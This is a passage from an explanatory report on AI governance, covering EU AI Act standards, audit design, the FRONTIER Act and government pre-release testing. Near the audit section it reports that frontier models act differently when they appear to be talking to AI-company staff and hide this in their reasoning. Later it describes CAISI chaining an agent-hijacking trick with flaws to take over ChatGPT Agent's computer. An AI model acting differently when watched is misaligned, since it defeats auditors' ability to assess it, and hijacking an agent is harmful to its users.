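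Governments can also promote certification by buying only certified products. Other customers remain free to choose, but a supplier that wants the government contract has to comply, and it will often apply the same procedures to everything it sells. Private contracts work similarly. If the accounting firm's contract requires a 42001 certificate and the supplier lets it lapse, the firm can end the contract or claim damages without proving that the chatbot is dangerous.

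Courts may refer to a standard when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Following a common standard is usually good evidence of care, but it isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. An AI developer that follows a weak standard could be held liable in the same way.

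### The European route for one product

European product law uses standards more systematically. Take software that ranks job applicants by reading their CVs. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that employment is one of eight areas in which the act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. The other areas include education, law enforcement and border control. The maker of the CV software would proceed as follows:

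1. **Legal requirements.** Articles 9 to 15 of the act cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system for the company.
2. **Harmonised standards.** The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to turn these requirements into technical detail. It then checks each finished standard against the act, as its European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and lists those that pass in the EU's Official Journal.
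3. **Presumption of conformity.** A maker that follows a listed standard gets the benefit of the doubt on the requirements it covers. An authority can still challenge the product, but it needs evidence. A maker may use another method, though it then has to show that the method is good enough.
4. **Conformity assessment.** For employment software, the maker checks its own product and documents the result. The act doesn't require an outside body.
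5. **Declaration and CE mark.** The maker signs a declaration that the product complies, adds the CE mark, which can be digital, and registers the product in an EU database.
6. **After the sale.** The maker monitors the product, reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment after a substantial change. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 6% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. Article 10 requires the maker to look for bias in its data and take appropriate measures, but the act doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap. A good standard could specify how to measure the gap, how many applicants to measure it on, and perhaps how large a gap needs correcting. Without one, the maker decides whether three percentage points is acceptable, and an authority may disagree after thousands of people have applied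 for jobs.

The CE mark on software that screens applicants can rest entirely on the maker's own assessment, although a rejected applicant might assume that someone independent has tested it. A company selling certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards or official common specifications in full. Otherwise, an outside organisation called a notified body must assess it. If medical law already requires outside assessment of a medical device, that assessment also covers the AI requirements.

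The act requires makers to state in the instructions how accurate their software is and how they measured that accuracy. Buyers can use this information, which a 42001 certificate doesn't give them, to compare two products whose makers used comparable tests.

### Late standards and new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The briefing gives the later deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The Commission had not listed any AI standards in the Official Journal by either date.

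The first was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the standards bodies approved the text in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, which was about 41 months after the Commission's request. The other standards were still in development that month. The cybersecurity draft, for example, had reached public enquiry only in May, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

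EN 18286 is another standard for managing a company. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives makers a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17. The standard won't settle whether a three-point gap between men and women is acceptable. A company that already follows 42001 has a head start, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes a mapping between the act's obligations and such a company's existing system. However, a 42001 certificate doesn't by itself bring a presumption of conformity.

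The delay helped to postpone the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites late standards and late national preparations as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Two new dates apply:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
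| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is now handled separately. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission has to put equivalent requirements into machinery law, and those requirements should apply by the second of these dates.

The postponement was reasonable for small software firms that would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But it also makes job applicants wait 16 months longer for protection because private committees finished late. The committees' work was new and difficult, but companies that want the rules delayed also have little reason to hurry their engineers on those committees.

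Frontier models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. It points developers to the EU's code of practice instead, but according to the Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

### What certificates have achieved in other fields

Like ISO 42001, the older standards ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) cover procedures and leave most targets to the company. Researchers have had time to study what happened to companies that adopted these older standards.

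As with other voluntary schemes, the companies that join may already have been better run. Suppose certified factories average 2 accidents a year, down from 2.3 before they joined, while other factories average 4, down from 4.1 over the same period. Accidents fell by 0.2 more in the certified factories, so certification accounts for about 0.2 of the current difference of 2, and the other 1.8 existed before they joined. Even 0.2 is too high if the certified factories also hired better safety managers around the time they joined.

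David Levine and Michael Toffel partly addressed this problem in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). They studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not.

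Matching can't remove differences that the researchers couldn't observe. A company might seek a certificate because it expects to grow, or because a large customer has promised it an order if it gets one. In the second case the certificate does cause the growth, but by opening a market rather than improving the product. The injury results are more relevant to safety, and they are modest, as one might expect from a standard that isn't mainly about safety.

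In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied a case in which the standard and its purpose matched more closely. They compared emissions at more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and compliance records and statistically modeled the decision to seek certification. The model reduces the selection problem but does not eliminate it, because it relies on assumptions about why facilities seek certification.

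The result is encouraging for 42001, because ISO 14001 has weak penalties and sets no emissions limits. But the certified facilities also faced legal limits and government inspectors, and a management system may work better when it helps a company meet a binding rule. A similar study of 42001 would also lack data comparable to the emissions figures that regulators held for each facility.

### An industry standards body for frontier AI

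Frontier developers want a body of their own partly because ISO and CEN are slow. In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In his plan, a model counts as frontier if it reaches set scores on a list of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so this definition would avoid a weakness of laws based on computing power. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body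 would eventually write its own secret tests, so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that his essay led to talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency under the SEC, and that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

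The version the companies went on to plan has no government supervision. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays reporting by The Information, gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- set qualifications for auditors
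- write guidelines for reporting incidents
- define how voluntary commitments should work in practice

The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, and were still debating whether it should test models itself. They had wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first.

SAFA could be useful without legal power. If three leading developers used the same definition of an incident, outsiders could compare their figures for the first time. A commitment with an agreed meaning would also be easier to audit than one that each company interprets for itself, as OpenAI did with its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers will find it harder to agree on tests that might delay a release.

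### What a law would add

The research organisation RAND has compared ways of enforcing standards for one part of the problem, protecting frontier models from theft and misuse. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They then outlined four approaches for AI:

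| Approach | Who has to comply | Strongest sanction | Expected security | Expected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate, with public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low |
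| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured effects. Mitch and his colleagues also expect the first approach to burden companies most. They see an advantage in industry certification, because companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them. However, a voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough to attract members, and SAFA would have to as well.

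Thomas explains how a statute solves this problem for FINRA. A brokerage must join FINRA to trade securities with the public, so it can't escape a strict rule by leaving. If FINRA finds a violation, it can fine, suspend or permanently bar the member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules, however, could leave, release its model early and take customers from the members that stayed. SAFA could expel a member, but the member could go on selling its models.

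Legal backing would also bring supervision. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while major ones often take a few months. Thomas would separate minor and major changes in the same way for AI, so an update to a test could take effect immediately, whereas an ISO standard typically takes three years.

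A statute could also exempt safety agreements between rivals from competition law. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

His suspicion has some basis in the history of finance. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers already belonged to a self-regulatory organisation under the SEC's supervision. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, including seats for the public.

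Under Thomas's proposal, every member of an AI body would have a seat on its board. He would balance them with independent directors, protect whistleblowers and let the supervising agency sue if the body failed to act. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wants the federal government to have the power from the start to block releases, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests. Companies would have less influence over a federal agency than over a board they sit on, but the agency would have more trouble recruiting experts.

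## Independent audits of developers

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to engage outside auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to have an audit every year from 2028. Watchdogs and journalists do much of the checking now, but unlike auditors, they cannot look at records that developers never publish. However, auditors usually work for the companies they examine, and an experiment with Indian factories found that this can badly distort their reports.

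### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to let no more than 100 employees copy a model's weights. An audit might go like this:

1. The developer chooses an auditor and agrees a fee. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, or pay the fee from a fund to which all developers contribute.
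2. They settle the yardstick, meaning what the auditor will compare the company with. It could be a law or a technical standard, but here it is the developer's own framework.
3. The auditor reads the test records, looks up which accounts can copy the weights and interviews the security staff.
4. She reports that the tests took place on time, but that 130 employees could copy the weights.
5. Someone decides whether to publish the whole report, a redacted version or nothing.
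6. Someone acts on it. The board can tell staff to remove 30 people's access, and a regulator may be able to seek a fine. If nobody with power over the company reads the report, all 130 may keep their access.

This audit would show that the developer exceeded its promised limit of 100 employees, but not whether that limit was sensible. A rival whose framework allows 1,000 employees would pass with 900. A compliance audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, can therefore favour the less careful company.

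Assessing whether the framework is adequate would correct this, but it is much harder. Competent assessors could easily disagree, because they have to estimate how likely it is that one of 100 employees will steal the weights or be tricked by a hacker, and how much harm a thief could do with them.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Someone assessing adequacy could have asked whether such use was safe without those safeguards, whatever the framework required.

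### An experiment with auditors' incentives

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year. As safeguards, auditors needed a government certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

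Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try something different. They randomly put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
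- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the technicians' more closely earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, technicians rechecked a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under each system.

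| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors found a reading within the legal limit than technicians did (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share of auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Share of technicians' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the ordinary system, auditors seem to have invented many of these numbers, choosing values that would pass without looking suspicious. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed one, so better incentives improved the reports even when the auditors stayed the same.

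Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and her colleagues capped the highest values, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

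The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those far above it. Honest audits had the most effect on these plants because they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

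The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since auditors' reported pollution figures jumped when the bonuses began. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

Random assignment would be less effective for frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI may have a dozen developers and only a few qualified auditors, who would keep meeting the same clients. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

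Rechecking should transfer better, since a second team could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. The results might differ for innocent reasons, such as how skilfully each team writes its prompts, so a regulator would need to know how much results normally vary before accusing anyone of lying.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs or promotion. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates that they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

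The central calculation is the impact ratio. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it could face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if software plays a large enough part in an employment decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such software or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the audits had ratios above 0.8. The software may have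 been mostly fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city wasn't much better at telling these employers apart. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department has promised to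 adopt most of his recommendations.

Even a posted ratio may not mean much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also leave out some historical data if it discloses the choice. If a tool performed badly in 2023 and well in 2024, an audit of 2024 alone would show better results than one of both years. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe further problems with data reliability and with which demographic groups the tests cover. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that sells help with compliance.

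Laws on frontier AI avoid the first of New York's problems, because a regulator can identify a dozen companies that train very large models much more easily than thousands of employers that might use hiring software. But an audit law that requires no particular result could have the same weakness in either field.

### New state laws on auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires the annual audit and also sets rules on what auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little should find the audit fairly easy to pass.

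California regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems. A state agency will convene working groups on standards, and the organisations must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend its own licensing system.

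A developer in California can still decline an audit. But the two laws could make other audit duties more useful, since a company that needs an auditor for Illinois or the White House accord could choose one that meets California's requirements.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and license verifiers.

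The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Two larger tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each brings its own kind of audit:

| | Compliance audit | Assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
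| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | A competent outsider, with no financial interest between the two | An independent verification organisation with a federal licence |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted copy |

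Very large developers would need both. Because the tiers depend partly on spending, the bill could cover well-funded start-ups whose low sales exempt them from most of California's duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Scott Franklin, says the bill covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, in June, would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to be audited twice a year.

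A compliance audit that finds violations could lead to large penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. If the developer in the earlier example let 130 employees copy its weights for 60 days, it could face a penalty of $60 million.

The consequences of an inadequate framework are less clear. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that response is enough. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. If the verifier believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section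 Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a danger becomes imminent.

The definition of acceptable risk is also weak. Safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the worked example of safety spending, expected harm was $100 million if the developer spent nothing. If the model's benefits were worth $500 million, the developer would pass this test without spending anything on safety, even though spending $9 million would reduce expected harm by $90 million. A better test would require any further precaution that is worth its cost. The Under Secretary could partly make up for this weakness through minimum requirements for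 frameworks.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its referral to two House committees on 23 July and no further action as of September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped at the time for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a package that included the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was unclear what form their work on AI would take.

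Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already favour audits. According to CBS News, OpenAI also supports having an outsider take on the harder task of deciding whether a company's safety measures are rigorous enough.

### Licensed private regulators

The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act resemble a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed.

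Suppose the government decides that no model may give meaningful help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might use expert testers, and another might monitor users' conversations continuously. If the second method works better, companies can switch to it without waiting for a new law. Fathom makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, which sets one public standard and lets verifiers develop their own tests.

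Competition could also make the regulators worse. A developer may prefer the most lenient regulator, so the government has to detect lenient ones and remove them. It can do this fairly quickly where failures, such as wrong tax advice, are common. It would struggle to detect leniency about rare disasters, because even a lenient regulator's clients would probably go years without one.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce another verifier's findings. Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too risky, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That exception is fair, but it gives verifiers a reason to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, and developers could miss the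 important ones.

The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations could afford to examine a model that might do a billion dollars of damage. But immunity this broad means a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

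### What auditors need to see

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When developers provide more, they do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

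- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a review of risks across the whole company.
- Levels 3 and 4 take even less on trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result.

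They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet practical, so even the best audits available now can't rule out that a determined company has deceived the auditor.

Auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power and its records of safety decisions. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. Many of the proposal's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might gain business from it. Still, the proposed access resembles what companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers.

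Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer can explain in ten minutes why a test was repeated four times, which an outsider might never work out from the files.

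Audits also go out of date. If an auditor approves a chatbot's filters in March and the developer connects it to users' email in April, the approval may no longer mean much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a verifier to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

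A model may behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that frontier models change their answers depending on who they appear to be talking to, and are more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The average effects were small, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. An auditor may therefore need to test a model under conditions that look like ordinary use.

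### Who decides what the public learns

When Amodei invited outside evaluators into Anthropic in September 2026, he said they could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

Critics doubted that this distinction would hold. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She also called giving evaluators desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because they may become reluctant to criticise staff they socialise with.

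Some audit reports contain information that should stay secret. Suppose an auditor finds that one trick gets past a model's biological safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts. Describing the trick publicly would help criminals, but the auditor could publish the success rate alone, which would help customers and regulators. The company may claim that publishing either is dangerous, and an outsider who has seen neither can't tell whether it is right.

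An opinion article in Financial Express in November proposed letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what may be kept secret. The company could correct errors and point out dangerous details, but the evaluator would control the conclusions. The published version would explain any redactions and mention any serious disagreement. According to the article, both Amodei and OpenAI already accept some form of editorial independence for evaluators, so the remaining dispute is mainly about who decides what counts as a legitimate secret.

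The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact an assessment to protect trade secrets or security, but the government would make the final decision. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general objected, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction, reading the full report if necessary. This is better than leaving redactions to the company, although journalists and researchers couldn't start a review.

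### A shortage of auditors

Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. If that means 15 specialities, the six companies in the White House accord will need 90 experts between them, many of whom could earn far more by developing AI.

Strict rules on independence make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The people who best understand frontier models have often worked at a frontier developer and may still own shares in it. A two-year wait would make them more independent but leave their knowledge two years out of date.

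The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for this. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for it, and developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. But a regulator that needs more verifiers quickly will be tempted to license weak ones.

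### The argument that audits are a formality

A sceptic could expect the developer to write a vague framework, choose an auditor who wants to be hired again, and redact the awkward parts of the report. Customers would see the word "audited" and stop asking questions. An audit like this could be worse than none, because it would replace justified doubt with false confidence. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, warn about a "checkbox exercise".

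The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The example also supports sceptics, since fear of such a collapse didn't prevent the bad audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar one for AI.

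The sceptic's argument is strongest when a company is being deliberately deceptive, but companies also break their own rules by accident. The managers in the earlier example may not have known that 130 people could copy the weights, and even a friendly auditor would probably tell them. A signed report also gives prosecutors a record to use if the company or the auditor has lied.

The better reply is that Gujarat's audits were largely a formality until the incentives changed. The FRONTIER Act contains only some of the changes that the researchers made there:

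| Change in Gujarat | Nearest provision in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None; the developer chooses, though verifiers of adequacy need a licence |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | None; a compliance auditor's pay can't depend on the result |
| Random rechecks | The Under Secretary can order another assessment, but doesn't have to |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None; a verifier can lose its licence for poor work |

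A central fund would be easy to run with so few developers, but it would require a change to the bill. Random rechecks might not require one, because the Under Secretary could announce that another verifier will repeat a fixed share of each assessment. The auditors in Gujarat knew in advance that one reading in five would be rechecked, but not which ones.

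## Government testing of AI models before release

Government testers examine the model itself, whereas auditors mostly examine a company's promises and records. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few private firms have. American and British developers submit unreleased models for testing by agreement, while China requires an assessment before a chatbot is released to the public. The American arrangement came under strain in June 2026, when the Commerce Department effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release, although government testers had already examined its safeguards.

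### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the country's technology ministry, also began as an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Both rely on developers' consent, unlike the EU's AI Office, which can evaluate a model under the AI Act. CAISI's position is insecure because Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A draft House bill from June would have authorised CAISI and funding of $100 million a year.

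In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

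CAISI mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The British institute tests for similar risks and also studies whether models could escape human control. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing that version shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them, while testing the ordinary version shows how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

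Neither institute has a standard testing period. Their joint reports from late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 warn that testing time was limited and that longer testing might have found more. The institutes gave the developers their findings before release, and the developers decided what to do about them.

The public learns much less. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, but it has published only a few reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. People outside government and the companies therefore often depend on a few sentences in the developer's system card. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, which it can download and test without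 anyone's permission.

### Weaknesses that government testers found

In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI showed that an attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the agent but did this part of the work after its release, when customers were already using it.

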